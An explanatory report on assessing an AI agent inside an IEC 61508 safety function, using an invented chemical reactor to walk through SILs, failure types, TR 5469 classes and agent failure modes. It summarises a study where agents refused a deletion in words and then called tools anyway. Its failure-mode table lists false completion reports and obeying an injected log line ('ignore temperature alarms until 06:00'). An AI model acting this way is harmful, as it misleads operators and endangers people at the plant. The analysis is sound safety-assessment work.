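# Assessing an AI agent as part of a safety function under IEC 61508

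## What does IEC 61508 ask of a safety function, and what is an agent layer?

IEC 61508 is an international standard for the electrical, electronic and programmable systems that protect people, property and the environment from dangerous industrial equipment. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issued the first edition in 1998 and the second in 2010. The first four of its seven parts are mandatory for anyone who claims compliance, and the other three give guidance and worked methods. Committees in particular industries have derived their own standards from it, such as IEC 61511 for refineries, chemical works and other process plants. IEC circulated a draft third edition for voting in 2025, but *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, still treats the 2010 edition as current.

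IEC 61508 covers functional safety, the term IEC (2022) uses for the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. The standard therefore covers a sensor that detects an overfull storage tank and the valve that then closes, but not a dike around the tank, which protects without sensing or doing anything.

Before the 1980s, safety systems used electromechanical relays for their logic. When programmable logic controllers (industrial computers that run a fixed program) arrived, many engineers doubted that they belonged in safety work. Lundteigen lists the objections: software was less transparent than hardwired relays, its faults could stay hidden until rare operating conditions triggered them, people could change it too easily, and software engineering had no mature methods for safety-critical programs. IEC 61508 grew out of this dispute and addressed the objections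 with rules for specifying, building, checking and maintaining such systems. Most of the objections apply even more strongly to an AI agent.

### The equipment, the hazard and the safety function

The example throughout this report is an invented chemical reactor, and every figure given for it is an assumption. The reactor mixes liquids that give off heat as they react, and cooling water carries the heat away. If the cooling fails, the contents warm up and react faster, which gives off still more heat. This thermal runaway can burst the vessel. Two actions stop it: closing the feed valve, which cuts off fresh reactant, and opening a quench valve, which floods the vessel with a cold liquid that halts the reaction.

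Part 4 of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), defines the terms used here. The reactor is the equipment under control, meaning the machine or plant that creates the hazard. The ordinary control system, which holds the temperature steady during production, is separate from this equipment. A hazardous event is one that may result in harm, here the vessel bursting. The safe state is the state of the equipment when safety is achieved, here a closed feed and a cold, unreactive mixture. IEC adds that some equipment is safe only while it is being controlled, but this example assumes that a quenched reactor stays cold without further action.

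A safety function is an action that brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, for one specific hazardous event. A demand is an occasion when the function is needed, such as each cooling failure in the example. The description of a safety function states what has to happen, which engineers derive from a hazard analysis, and how dependably it has to happen, which they derive from a risk assessment. In an illustration from IEC's 2022 overview, a valve must open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar, and the function must reduce the risk by a factor of 150.

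A safety function is physically a chain of sensors that measure the process, a logic solver (usually a safety-certified programmable controller) that decides whether to act, and final elements, such as valves, that carry out the action. To "trip" the reactor means to trigger this chain. Any reliability target applies to the whole chain.

The standard organises the work on a safety function into a lifecycle of 16 phases. For the reactor, the lifecycle would run roughly as follows:

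1. Engineers draw the boundary of the equipment under control, identify its hazards, and decide how much risk reduction it needs and which safety functions or other measures should supply it.
2. They write a safety requirements specification, which records each function with its trip points, response time, safe state and required dependability.
3. They design, build and install the system, while planning its validation, operation and maintenance.
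4. They validate the installed system at the plant before start-up.
5. Staff operate and test it for what may be 10 to 30 years, recording failures and recalculating its reliability, until the plant retires it.

Any modification requires returning to whichever earlier phase it affects. Lundteigen points out that even a new trip point can require revisiting the hazard analysis.

### Safety integrity levels and the two failure measures

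The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for the required dependability, from SIL 1, the lowest, to SIL 4, the highest. Each level corresponds to a range of numerical failure measures. Lundteigen gives the ranges below. The third column is the reciprocal of the second.

| SIL | PFDavg: average probability of dangerous failure on demand (low demand) | Risk reduction factor | PFH: average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (high or continuous demand) |
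|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

The measure that applies depends on how often demands occur. Lundteigen and Rausand describe the standard's three modes in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*. In low-demand mode, demands occur less than once a year on average. In high-demand mode, they occur more often, but the function still acts only when there is a demand. In continuous mode, the function works all the time as part of normal operation.

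Two measures exist because a broken safety function leads to harm by a different route in each case. A low-demand function sits idle for most of its life. The quench valve might stick in January without anyone noticing, and harm follows only if the cooling fails before the next test reveals the fault. What matters is the chance that the function happens to be broken when the demand comes, and the frequency of the hazardous event is then a simple product:

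frequency of hazardous event = frequency of demands × PFDavg

If the reactor's cooling fails once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year, a safety function with a PFDavg of 0.01 fails to prevent a runaway 0.001 times a year, or once in a thousand years.

When a safety function operates in continuous mode, a hazardous event follows almost immediately after a dangerous failure, according to an NTNU course book. There is no separate demand rate to multiply by, so the frequency of dangerous failures is roughly the frequency of hazardous events. High-demand functions are also measured by the frequency of dangerous failures, because a demand is likely to occur before a periodic test reveals the fault.

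PFDavg is an average because the probability that the equipment has failed rises between tests. Suppose a single valve suffers hidden dangerous failures at a constant rate λ, and staff test it at intervals of length τ. Shortly after a test the valve almost certainly works. The probability that it has failed by time t after the test is roughly λt, which reaches λτ just before the next test and so averages about λτ/2. If λ is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and staff test the valve once a year (8,760 hours), PFDavg is about 0.0088, inside the SIL 2 range. Testing every six months would halve it. Lundteigen cautions that more frequent testing only compensates for insufficient reliability and does not make the equipment itself more reliable. In a high-demand function the same valve would have a PFH of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which reaches only SIL 1, so a SIL 2 result in one column of the table does not carry over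 to the other.

Both measures count only dangerous failures, in which the function does not act when needed. A trip without cause wastes a batch but leaves the reactor safe, and the safety requirements specification sets a separate limit on such spurious trips.

A SIL sets two requirements besides its numerical target. The first is a minimum level of redundancy, so that a given number of faults cannot disable the function. Lundteigen compares this rule to brake pads because it limits how far engineers can rely on a flattering PFDavg calculated from optimistic failure rates. The rule is stricter for devices whose failure modes nobody can list with certainty. Programmable controllers usually fall into this class because of their software and complexity, and it is hard to see how an agent could avoid it. The second requirement concerns methods of work. The standard grades techniques for specification,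 programming and testing by SIL. For instance, automated checking for error-prone uses of a programming language carries no recommendation at SIL 1 and 2 but is "highly recommended" at SIL 3 and 4, so a developer who omits it at those levels must explain why.

### Random and systematic failures

These rules about method exist because only one of the two kinds of failure the standard recognises can be calculated. EEMUA's *Random Hardware Failure* defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from one or more degradation mechanisms in the hardware. Seals harden, contacts corrode and circuits age. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick, but engineers can estimate a failure rate from records of many similar valves and use it in formulas like the one above.

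A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, the specification, the software or the way people work, and it recurs whenever the conditions that expose the cause recur. Suppose the reactor should trip at 110 °C, but an engineer typed 180 °C into the controller. The function would fail in the same way at every loss of cooling. Adding a second controller with the same setting or replacing the hardware would not help. Only correcting the design, the process or the documents removes such a fault.

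These definitions don't always separate random from systematic failures clearly, even for conventional systems. IADC's *Random Failure*, an entry in a drilling industry glossary, counts a tired operator's slip in a routine task as a random failure, while IEC's 2022 overview lists human error among the causes of systematic failure. An agent's errors are even harder to classify, because a model does not wear out but may answer the same input correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

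Systematic failures often originate before a system enters service. IEC's overview reproduces findings from a study of 34 control system incidents published by the Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator. About two thirds of the primary causes arose before service: 44% in specification, 15% in design and implementation, and 6% in installation and commissioning. Another 15% arose in operation and maintenance, and 20% in changes after commissioning. Thirty-four incidents are too few for precise percentages, but specification was by far the largest source. This matters for learned software, because its specification is partly implicit in its training data.

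The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". It still permits the claim that a safety function achieves its numerical target failure measure if the system meets all the requirements of the standard. A SIL 2 claim therefore combines a calculation for the hardware with an argument that disciplined work has made systematic failures negligible by comparison, and for an agent nearly all the difficulty lies in that argument.

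The standard grades the strength of such an argument as systematic capability. In the definition quoted by Silmetric (2014), a functional safety consultancy, this is a measure from SC 1 to SC 4 of how confident engineers can be that an element withstands systematic failure as well as the specified SIL requires. An element is a component such as a transmitter, a controller or a piece of software. The SIL applies to the complete safety function and systematic capability to the elements in it, a distinction that IEC (2025) lists among the points clarified in the draft third edition. The term "SIL 2 agent" is therefore imprecise. The question is whether an agent, as one element of a SIL 2 function, can be shown to have the systematic capability that the function needs from it, which would normally be SC 2.

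### Verification, validation and functional safety assessment

Verification is one of three activities that produce and test the evidence. It checks the output of each phase against that phase's inputs. For the reactor, an engineer might compare the controller's program with the software design, and the software design with the specification. A system can pass verification at every phase and still be bad if the specification was wrong or the parts do not work together.

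Validation checks the finished system against its safety requirements. The team might simulate a loss of cooling on the installed equipment and confirm that the feed valve closes and the quench valve opens within the specified time. Machine learning engineers use "validation" more narrowly, to mean measuring a model on data held back from training, usually to choose between versions of it. Passing this kind of validation does not show that the finished system meets its safety requirements.

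A functional safety assessment is an independent judgement of whether functional safety has been achieved. The assessors read the main documents, question the people responsible and look for anything the project team overlooked. They spot-check the analyses rather than repeating them all. Lundteigen writes that process plants under IEC 61511 must be assessed before start-up and again at intervals during operation, for example every five years. How independent the assessors must be from the project depends on how serious the consequences of a failure could be.

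### The parts of an agent layer

An AI agent is software in which a learned model reads information, chooses actions and calls other programs to carry them out. The agent layer is everything that produces this behaviour: the model, its prompt, its memory, its tools and the program that runs them in a loop.

The model is a neural network, a large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which a training process adjusted to fit data, and not on rules written by an engineer. In current agents it is usually a language model, which takes a text and computes a probability for every possible next fragment. A program picks one fragment, appends it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The program commonly picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so identical inputs can lead to different outputs.

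The prompt is the text that the model receives. It contains standing instructions ("trip the reactor if cooling is lost") and the current data. The instructions make some outputs much more probable than others, but they do not control the model as strictly as program code controls a processor. Changing the wording can change the model's behaviour, sometimes in cases the editor did not have in mind.

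Memory is whatever the agent layer keeps from earlier steps or earlier days, such as a record of the current episode, stored notes or searchable documents. The layer's output can therefore depend on events well before the current readings.

Tools are functions that the model can call, for example to read a sensor, search the operator log, or command a valve. The model produces only text. When that text contains a correctly formed request, the surrounding program executes it, so the program's designers determine what the model can physically affect.

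In the control loop, the surrounding program assembles the prompt, runs the model, interprets the output, executes any tool request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, until the model gives a final answer or the loop reaches a limit. This program is ordinary software and can be verified as such. However, the number of rounds, and therefore the response time, can vary from one use to the next.

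A conventional trip rule ties a fixed action to a condition. A drawing in *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) labels the safety controller "If.. do". Lundteigen gives sample requirements for software that trips a reactor on high pressure. The controller reads three transmitters and trips if at least two are high. It must act within 500 milliseconds, and an invalid signal puts the system into a predefined safe state. If each transmitter reads either high or normal, there are eight possible combinations of inputs, and the rule trips in four of them. An engineer can list all eight and test each one, but can't do the same for an agent that also reads free text.

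Myklebust and colleagues name four difficulties with trained models in general: the model implements its specification only indirectly, its training data may be incomplete, its workings are hard to explain, and its output may be non-deterministic. Their diagram shows a model that turns input data into outputs. An agent has the same four difficulties, and its memory, tools and variable number of steps add to them.

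### The reactor with an agent in the chain

In the example, a hazard analysis has assigned the reactor's safety function a SIL 2 target in low-demand mode, so its PFDavg must be below 0.01. The existing design uses a fixed rule: when two of three temperature transmitters read above 110 °C, the safety controller closes the feed valve and opens the quench valve. Both actions must be complete within two minutes of the loss of cooling, because after that the quench can no longer stop the runaway.

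The plant's owner proposes to replace the fixed rule with an agent layer that would read the sensors, the alarms and the operator log, then decide whether to trip and which recovery action to command. This is a sensible aim, because a quench ruins the batch and the fixed rule cannot distinguish a real loss of cooling from two transmitters that have drifted out of calibration together. The rule also responds only after the temperature rises, while an operator's note about a noisy cooling pump might give warning an hour earlier.

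A demand could begin when the cooling pump stops and a low-flow alarm sounds. The control loop puts the readings, the alarm and the latest log entries into a prompt and runs the model. The model requests the pump's status, and the loop fetches it. On the second round, the model finds a log entry about maintenance staff's plan to switch pumps that night and has to weigh it against the rising temperature. It may then command the trip, or it may wait because it concludes that the standby pump is about to start.

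Waiting saves a batch if the standby pump starts, but if it does not start and the two minutes run out before the agent acts, the safety function has failed dangerously, even though every sensor, valve and processor worked as designed. The function also fails dangerously if the agent closes the feed but leaves the quench valve shut, or commands both actions after the deadline. The specification requires both actions in time, so an agent that is free to choose a recovery action can omit part of the safety function. The limit of 0.01 has to cover these failures as well as stuck valves and failed transmitters, so only part of it is available to the agent layer.

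## Do the standards allow an agent inside a safety function?

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which is still in force, advises against using artificial intelligence in a SIL 2 function like the reactor's, but it allows justified exceptions. The third edition is close to publication and would state for the first time which kinds of AI the standard covers. Its drafts use the classification in ISO/IEC TR 5469, under which an agent that decides whether to trip falls in the category with the most direct influence on safety. The agent probably also belongs to a class of technology for which no sufficient methods were known in 2024.

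### The rating in the 2010 edition

Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, grades techniques by SIL in a set of tables, one row of which is headed "artificial intelligence – fault correction". According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog article from the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, the standard makes no recommendation for or against AI at SIL 1 and lists it as "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4.

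"Not recommended" is weaker than a ban. Lundteigen, in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, explains that the phrase advises strongly against a technique, and that anyone who uses it anyway should justify the choice. Yet the same text states that the 2010 edition "does not permit" AI, which goes further than the rating. A justification would have to overcome the reasons given there. Part 3 lists properties that safety software should have, and Lundteigen picks out four that are hard to achieve with AI: a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. Much of the difficulty comes from the implicit specification and opaque workings of trained models. Lundteigen adds that reviewers cannot check such a model as they check program code, and that unexpected behaviour during a demand can make a dangerous situation worse.

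The four properties matter for any safety software, including the agent. This holds even if the row's heading is read, fairly, as covering only fault correction, whereas the agent would make the trip decision itself. The 2010 edition also contains one favourable remark, a passage in Part 7, quoted by Analog Devices, which says that AI can efficiently support supervisory actions in diverse channels, meaning parallel channels built on different principles. The passage describes AI in a supporting role, whereas the agent would replace the trip rule.

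The railway software standard, *Railway Applications*, has a similar table. A draft amendment would add examples of AI in areas that are not safety-critical and state that the table does not strictly apply to support tools. These changes would allow more use of AI outside safety functions without encouraging its use inside them.

### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical Indian edition. A technical report gives information but sets no requirements, and TR 5469 offers its classification only as an example. The drafts of the third edition of IEC 61508 nevertheless build on it.

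The classification has two axes. The usage level records how directly the AI affects a safety function:

- A1: the AI works inside the safety-related system and can make automated decisions for its function.
- A2: the AI works inside the safety-related system but cannot make such decisions. Diagnosis is the usual example.
- B1: engineers use the AI only during development, and the function they develop with it can make automated decisions.
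- B2: engineers use the AI only during development, and no automated decision-making is possible.
- C: the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- D: the AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because the design segregates the AI and controls its behaviour sufficiently.

The technology class indicates how far functional safety methods can cover the AI. In class I, engineers can develop and review the technology under existing standards. In class II, existing standards only partly cover it, but engineers can identify further requirements and methods that supply the missing properties. In class III, existing standards are not enough, and no known methods supply the missing properties.

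Some AI models belong to class I, because TR 5469 counts even linear functions and logical rules as AI models. Suppose engineers fit a formula with three coefficients to records of past batches to predict the reactor's temperature five minutes ahead. They can compare each coefficient with the reactor's heat balance and reject any that makes no physical sense. Once they have verified the learned parameters this way, they can treat the model as class I. A neural network's parameters are often too complex for such an analysis.

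A class applies to a single element, so one product can contain elements of different classes. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives the example of a neural network that runs on C++ libraries. Engineers can review the libraries under IEC 61508, which makes them class I, while the deep learning model that runs on them is more likely class II or III. (Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers, and language models are one example.) In the reactor's agent layer, the program that runs the loop and the code behind each tool could be class I. The model and its prompt are the difficult parts to assess.

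The table below gives the result for each combination.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2, C | Existing risk reduction concepts apply | Existing concepts plus additional requirements, chosen for the usage level | No sufficient methods known at publication in 2024 |
| D | Existing risk reduction concepts apply | Existing risk reduction concepts apply | Existing risk reduction concepts apply |

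The class III column is the same from A1 to C, so known methods do not cover a class III technology even if it is moved from the trip decision to diagnosis. They cover it only if it is segregated.

For class II, TR 5469 describes how a team can derive the additional requirements. It divides the making of an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data (which includes training), and processing inputs into outputs. For each stage, the team chooses the properties it wants, breaks them down into topics, selects methods for each topic and sets acceptance criteria. The team then has to show, in an overall argument, that these criteria agree with general criteria for acceptable risk, such as the rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. For the reactor, a property for the first stage might be that the data cover every cause of cooling failure listed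 in the hazard analysis, and the criterion might be a minimum number of examples for each cause.

Under a footnote to the classification, levels A1 to C allow only offline learning, in which training ends before the system enters service. Online learning, in which the system keeps adapting while it runs, is possible only at level D. According to the introduction to TR 5469, this is because a function that keeps changing moves steadily away from the behaviour engineers tested.

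This limit matters for agents even though their weights usually stay fixed in service. Suppose the reactor agent saves a note after one incident, "standby pump starts slowly, allow 40 seconds", and reads it during the next one. At the second demand it behaves differently from what the test team saw, although its weights haven't changed. It is debatable whether such a memory counts as online learning, but it has the effect the footnote is meant to prevent. An assessor could reasonably ask the owner of an agent at levels A1 to C to clear its memory after every episode or make its stored notes read-only.

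### Four versions of the reactor agent

The agent that the owner proposed works inside the safety function and its trip decision takes effect automatically, so its usage level is A1.

In a more modest version, the fixed rule still determines when to trip, and the agent looks for transmitters that have drifted out of calibration. This is level A2 as long as the agent only reports its findings to maintenance staff. TR 5469 adds that the evaluation can depend on how important the diagnosis is, and two changes to the design would make it important. The first is allowing the agent to disconnect a suspect transmitter. If two transmitters correctly read 115 °C and the agent disconnects both as faulty, the rule that needs two high readings can never trip. The agent would then in effect be making a trip decision, and level A1 would describe it better. The second is counting the agent's diagnosis in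 the reliability calculation. If the owner assumes that the agent finds 60% of the transmitters' hidden dangerous faults soon after they occur, the calculated rate of undetected dangerous faults falls by 60%. The SIL 2 result may then depend on that 60% figure, which someone has to prove.

The third version moves the agent into the ordinary control system, where it adjusts feed and cooling during production. The agent is no longer part of the safety function but still influences how often the function has to act, which is TR 5469's example of level C. If the agent's mistakes raise the number of demands from the assumed one in ten years to one every two years, runaways become five times as frequent, even though the safety function is unchanged. With more than one demand a year, the function would no longer be in low-demand mode and would need a different failure measure.

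An agent that controls the reactor well would instead reduce demands on the trip system, and the owner might then want to claim a lower demand rate and install a cheaper trip system. Level C would not cover an agent used this way. It includes AI that provides additional risk reduction only if a failure of the AI is not critical to the accepted level of risk, and claiming the reduction in the risk assessment makes the failure critical. Lundteigen describes a comparable limit for conventional equipment in layer of protection analysis, a method that multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the failure probability of each protective layer. Analysts may give the ordinary control system a failure probability no lower than 0.1, because a lower figure would credit it with the reliability of a SIL 1 safety function. They cannot give it any credit if it caused the event. By the same reasoning,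 an agent that runs the cooling could not count as protection against cooling failures that it causes.

In the last version, the agent receives a copy of the plant data over a one-way connection and writes shift reports. It cannot send anything to the controllers, the valves or the safety system. This is level D, provided the segregation is sufficient. TR 5469 mentions technical barriers such as a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps a program from accessing the rest of the system. But the agent can still affect the plant through the people who read its reports. If the maintenance manager reads in a report that the cooling pump is in good condition and postpones its overhaul, the agent has changed the demand rate, and the arrangement looks more like level C. The owner would have to control how staff use the reports as well as the agent's technical connections.

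An agent can also help build the safety function without running in it. If it drafts the trip program that engineers review and load into the safety controller, the usage level is probably B1, since the finished program makes automated decisions.

### Is a large language model class II or class III?

TR 5469 does not place deep learning models clearly in either class, so the owner has to argue for one. The class that applies determines whether there is any recognised route for the first three versions.

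The argument for class III starts with the free text in the operator log, which means that tests can sample only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Nobody can work out from the weights how the model would treat an unfamiliar log entry. A plant owner also normally buys a language model from a supplier that trained it for general use. The supplier has already completed the first two of TR 5469's three stages, data acquisition and training, and the owner may have no access to the records. A manufacturer that trains a small network on its own sensor data can at least produce evidence for all three stages.

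Those who favour class II can reply that the class depends on the properties a particular use requires. TR 5469 states that the effectiveness of additional methods differs between applications and usage levels, so the same model might be class II in one job and class III in another. Engineers can also make the job easier by freezing the model version, removing the random choice of output, replacing the free-text log with a form with a few fixed fields, and accepting only two answers, trip or no trip. TR 5469 offers several methods for such a component, including system-level testing, redundancy with diverse models, statistical evaluation and a supervision function that keeps the system within safe limits.

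This reply has two weaknesses. First, a supervision function limits the damage from a wrong answer but is not evidence that the model answers correctly. Relying on other equipment may be an excellent design, but it does not change the class of the model. Second, the restrictions remove much of the reason for using a language model. Once the inputs are a few fixed fields and the output is yes or no, a fixed rule or a small model that engineers can analyse might do the same work. The agent can also no longer act on the operator's note about a noisy pump.

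Class III is the more defensible classification for the agent the owner proposed, which takes free text as input and chooses among recovery actions. Class II requires someone to name the additional methods and show that they achieve the necessary risk reduction, and nobody has a complete set for this agent. The case for class II is stronger for the version that reports suspect transmitters, because its inputs are mostly numbers and technicians can check each report with a calibration instrument. Either classification could change, because the assessment of class III in TR 5469 applies as of its publication date, and a new verification method could move a technology into class II without any change to the technology.

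### The third edition and ISO/IEC TS 22440

Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026. In early December, IEC's project records still listed Part 1 (general requirements) and Part 3 as in development. The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* gives early 2027 as the release date. An owner who seeks approval now for the reactor agent must therefore work with the 2010 edition.

The draft of Part 1 that IEC circulated in February 2025 would apply the standard to "software technology class I" and, with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, to class II. A note relates these classes to what is generally called artificial intelligence and refers readers to TR 5469. The draft mentions class III only in another note, which allows engineers to apply the concept of SIL to the hardware that runs software of any class. The hardware calculation for a processor running a class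 III model could therefore be valid even though the standard would not cover the model's decisions.

The draft scope of Part 3, which covers software, is worded differently. It lists class I and then "software technology class II and III", without the condition that class II must also meet TS 22440. Taken literally, this would bring a class III agent under the software requirements of IEC 61508.

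Two points favour the narrower wording of Part 1. Part 3 applies only to software within the scope of Parts 1 and 2, so it can hardly cover a technology that Part 1 leaves out. The wider wording would also be hard to apply, because TR 5469 defines class III by the absence of sufficient methods. The difference is plausibly an editing error, since the sentence in Part 3 runs two words together and breaks oddly after class I. Part 1 was not edited perfectly either. It refers readers to clauses 3.2.15 to 3.2.17 of Part 4 for the definitions of the three classes, but in IEC's draft of Part 4, clause 3.2.17 defines the verification of software tools.

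IEC's summaries of the 2026 text do not resolve the conflict. The Part 1 summary mentions a clarification of the scope on artificial intelligence, by software technology class. The list of changes to Part 3 covers regression testing, software tools and data-driven systems, but not AI classes. An owner would be unwise to plan on the wider reading until the published scope clauses settle the question.

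Even on the narrower reading, class II depends on TS 22440, which is unfinished. A technical specification can contain requirements, unlike a technical report, but it has less standing than a full international standard. Experts from the ISO/IEC committee on AI and the IEC committee on functional safety are writing the TS 22440 series together, according to BSI, the British standards body. The series covers AI within a safety function, a conventional safety function that guards a system controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. Part 3 contains worked examples. Voting and comments on its committee draft, a stage before final approval and publication, closed on 10 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence* project record. If the third edition appears before TS 22440, it will allow class II on conditions that have not yet been published.

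There are signs that the delay has technical causes. In a symposium abstract, exida, a functional safety certification company, describes the path to AI in safety systems as longer than people first expected and asks whether the proposed methods suit the task or whether crucial methods remain undiscovered. A message on a system safety mailing list, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, describes a less ambitious aim for the series, which is to bring the basics of functional safety management, such as control of requirements and configurations, to AI developers who are used to trying out a system and being pleased when it behaves well. Better management would help any project, but it would not by itself supply the methods that class III lacks.

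### What British authorities expect

Conforming to a standard is one way to persuade a British authority that a plant is safe, but there are others. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) is guidance from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a professional body. Former inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive and the Office for Nuclear Regulation contributed to it, though it does not represent either authority's position. According to the guidance, enforcing authorities in the United Kingdom require a demonstration, where necessary, that a system is safe. For established technology, the owner normally provides this by conforming to standards and recognised codes of practice. Where none exist, the owner can argue from first principles. The guidance recommends a precautionary approach when the consequences could be severe and there is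 uncertainty, and both conditions hold for an agent that guards against a burst vessel.

According to the IET paper, there is a gap between the methods used to build AI and those that safety standards recommend, which developers are expected to fill with alternative safety arguments. The developer would identify the purpose of each requirement of IEC 61508 and offer other evidence that the system achieves it. For instance, the standard calls for automated checks of program code in order to find design faults before the system enters service. The owner can run these checks on the loop program, but would need another way to find faults in the model before service, one that works well enough for SIL 2. This first-principles route therefore frees the owner from the "not recommended" rating, but the owner still lacks suitable methods, which is the same reason the agent is in class III. The route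 is more promising for the agent that writes shift reports, for which the owner only has to demonstrate that the segregation works.

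## How does an agent fail, and are its failures random or systematic?

An assessor needs a list of the ways the reactor agent can fail before judging whether any method could cover the agent. Two studies from 2026 supply most of the evidence, one from bug reports and one from experiments, but neither includes an agent in a safety function.

### Faults that developers reported

Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, collected problem reports and code corrections from 40 widely used open-source projects for building and running agents. They used a language model to remove entries that did not concern a fault, which left 13,602, and drew a sample of 385 that kept the proportions of frameworks, libraries, tools and applications. Two of the researchers read every sampled entry and recorded what was broken, what the developers had noticed and what had caused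 it. They built their list of categories as they read, and ended with 34 fault types in 14 categories and four groups.

| Group | Faults | Largest category in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reasoning and control | 86 | Interaction with the language model (48) |
| Context and memory | 67 | Interpretation of inputs (59) |
| Tools, integration and actuation | 62 | Access to files, databases and other resources (21) |
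| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 | Software dependencies and environment (72) |

The published counts add up to 370, 15 fewer than the sample, but most of the faults were clearly ordinary software defects in the program around the model. The most common root cause, at 28%, was a mismatch between the data format that one component produced and the format that the next one expected, followed by changes in outside software libraries at 22%. In the reactor, a format mismatch could occur if a tool returned "n/a" when a transmitter was offline and the loop program converted this to 0 °C. The model would then receive data showing a cold reactor. Engineers can find such a defect with conventional reviews and tests.

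In only 24 faults, or 6.8% of those with a recorded symptom, the agent behaved wrongly without necessarily crashing, for instance by repeating steps or ignoring its assigned role. Half of these came from how the software tracked its state. The true share is probably higher, because people only report bugs they notice. The researchers also excluded reports that nobody could reproduce, and an error that appears in one run out of fifty is likely to be among those. One of the 145 developers they surveyed wrote that many failures are outputs that look correct but are logically wrong. The developers otherwise found the list realistic, rating the relevance of its fault types at 3.97 out of 5 on average.

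These figures are shares of reports. They give no failure rate, since nobody counted how often the agents ran without trouble.

### Agents that act against their own words

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, tested seven models as agents. Each agent had three tools, for reading files, running code and writing files, and could take up to ten turns. Two of the four tasks were dilemmas, such as moving a patient up a waiting list to save a child. Of the other two, one was a malicious request to delete a patient's record "just for fun", and the other was a harmless request to calculate an average profit from a file.

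Yu and colleagues use "safety drift" to mean that an agent declares a safe intention and then acts against it. In one task, six of the seven models refused in words to delete a database record, but four of those six then used their tools anyway. In one run, the agent called the deletion unethical and illegal, read the database file several times and then tried to run code that would remove the record. The scoring counted any tool call in this task as a violation, even one that only read a file.

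The paper uses "operational hallucination" to mean that an agent keeps acting in ways that don't fit the actual state of its task. It measures this by counting runs with three or more identical tool calls in a row. Three of the seven models did this in the deletion task and one did it in the harmless task. In one run of the harmless task, an agent worked out the correct average early and then repeated the calculation until its turns ran out.

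The published results come from a single run per model and task, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed neither problem. The models, which also include GPT-4o, are now old, so the results give little indication of how often a current agent would fail. They do show that an agent's text is poor evidence of what it has done. In a safety function, the dangerous mismatch is the reverse of the one in the experiment, where the agent writes that it has tripped the reactor but sends no command to the valves.

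### Failure modes by component

The list below combines these findings with the parts of the agent layer. The last column applies each failure mode to the reactor.

| Component | Failure mode | Example in the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Model, reading its inputs | Misread state | The agent takes a stopped cooling pump for a running one. |
| Model, deciding | Wrong plan | It waits for the standby pump when only a trip can stop the runaway, or closes the feed without opening the quench valve. |
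| Model, calling tools | Wrong tool or argument | It opens the quench valve of the neighbouring reactor. |
| Memory | Stale memory | It relies on a note that the standby pump starts within 40 seconds, although the pump is now away for repair. |
| Control loop | Endless loop | It requests the pump's status again and again and never decides. |
| Control loop and model server | Late answer | It commands both valves correctly, but after 150 seconds. |
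| Model, reporting | False report of completion | It reports an open quench valve without having sent the command. |
| Prompt and other inputs | Obedience to injected text | It reads "ignore temperature alarms until 06:00" in the operator log and complies. |

Security researchers call the last failure mode prompt injection and usually assume an attacker. The reactor agent could fail this way without an attacker. A technician might write that sentence for colleagues who are calibrating a transmitter, and the model cannot reliably distinguish a note about the plant from an instruction to itself.

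One failure mode often leads to another. An outdated note about the standby pump can lead to a wrong plan, and the agent may then keep checking the pump's status until it misses the deadline. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in their bug reports, where faults from early steps often surfaced only several steps later. Anyone investigating a late answer therefore has to examine the agent's earlier steps as well as its timing.

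Whether an error is dangerous also depends on the state of the plant. FMEA worksheets, covered later, record the effects of each failure mode.

### Why the same situation can produce different actions

On one run the agent may trip the reactor, and on the next it may wait, although the plant is in the same state. The most familiar reason is sampling, the random choice of each next fragment of text, or token. The probabilities come from a score z that the model gives every token:

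probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the model's sampling temperature. A low T concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high T spreads it out. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a case with four tokens that score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Suppose these were the reactor agent's scores for "trip", "wait", "query" and "alarm". At T = 1 the probability of "trip" is 0.64, so the agent does something else in more than a third of runs, even though "trip" has the highest score. At T = 0.5 the probability of "trip" rises to 0.87.

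A single different token can change everything after it, because the model's scores for later tokens depend on the text so far, and a different tool call returns different data.

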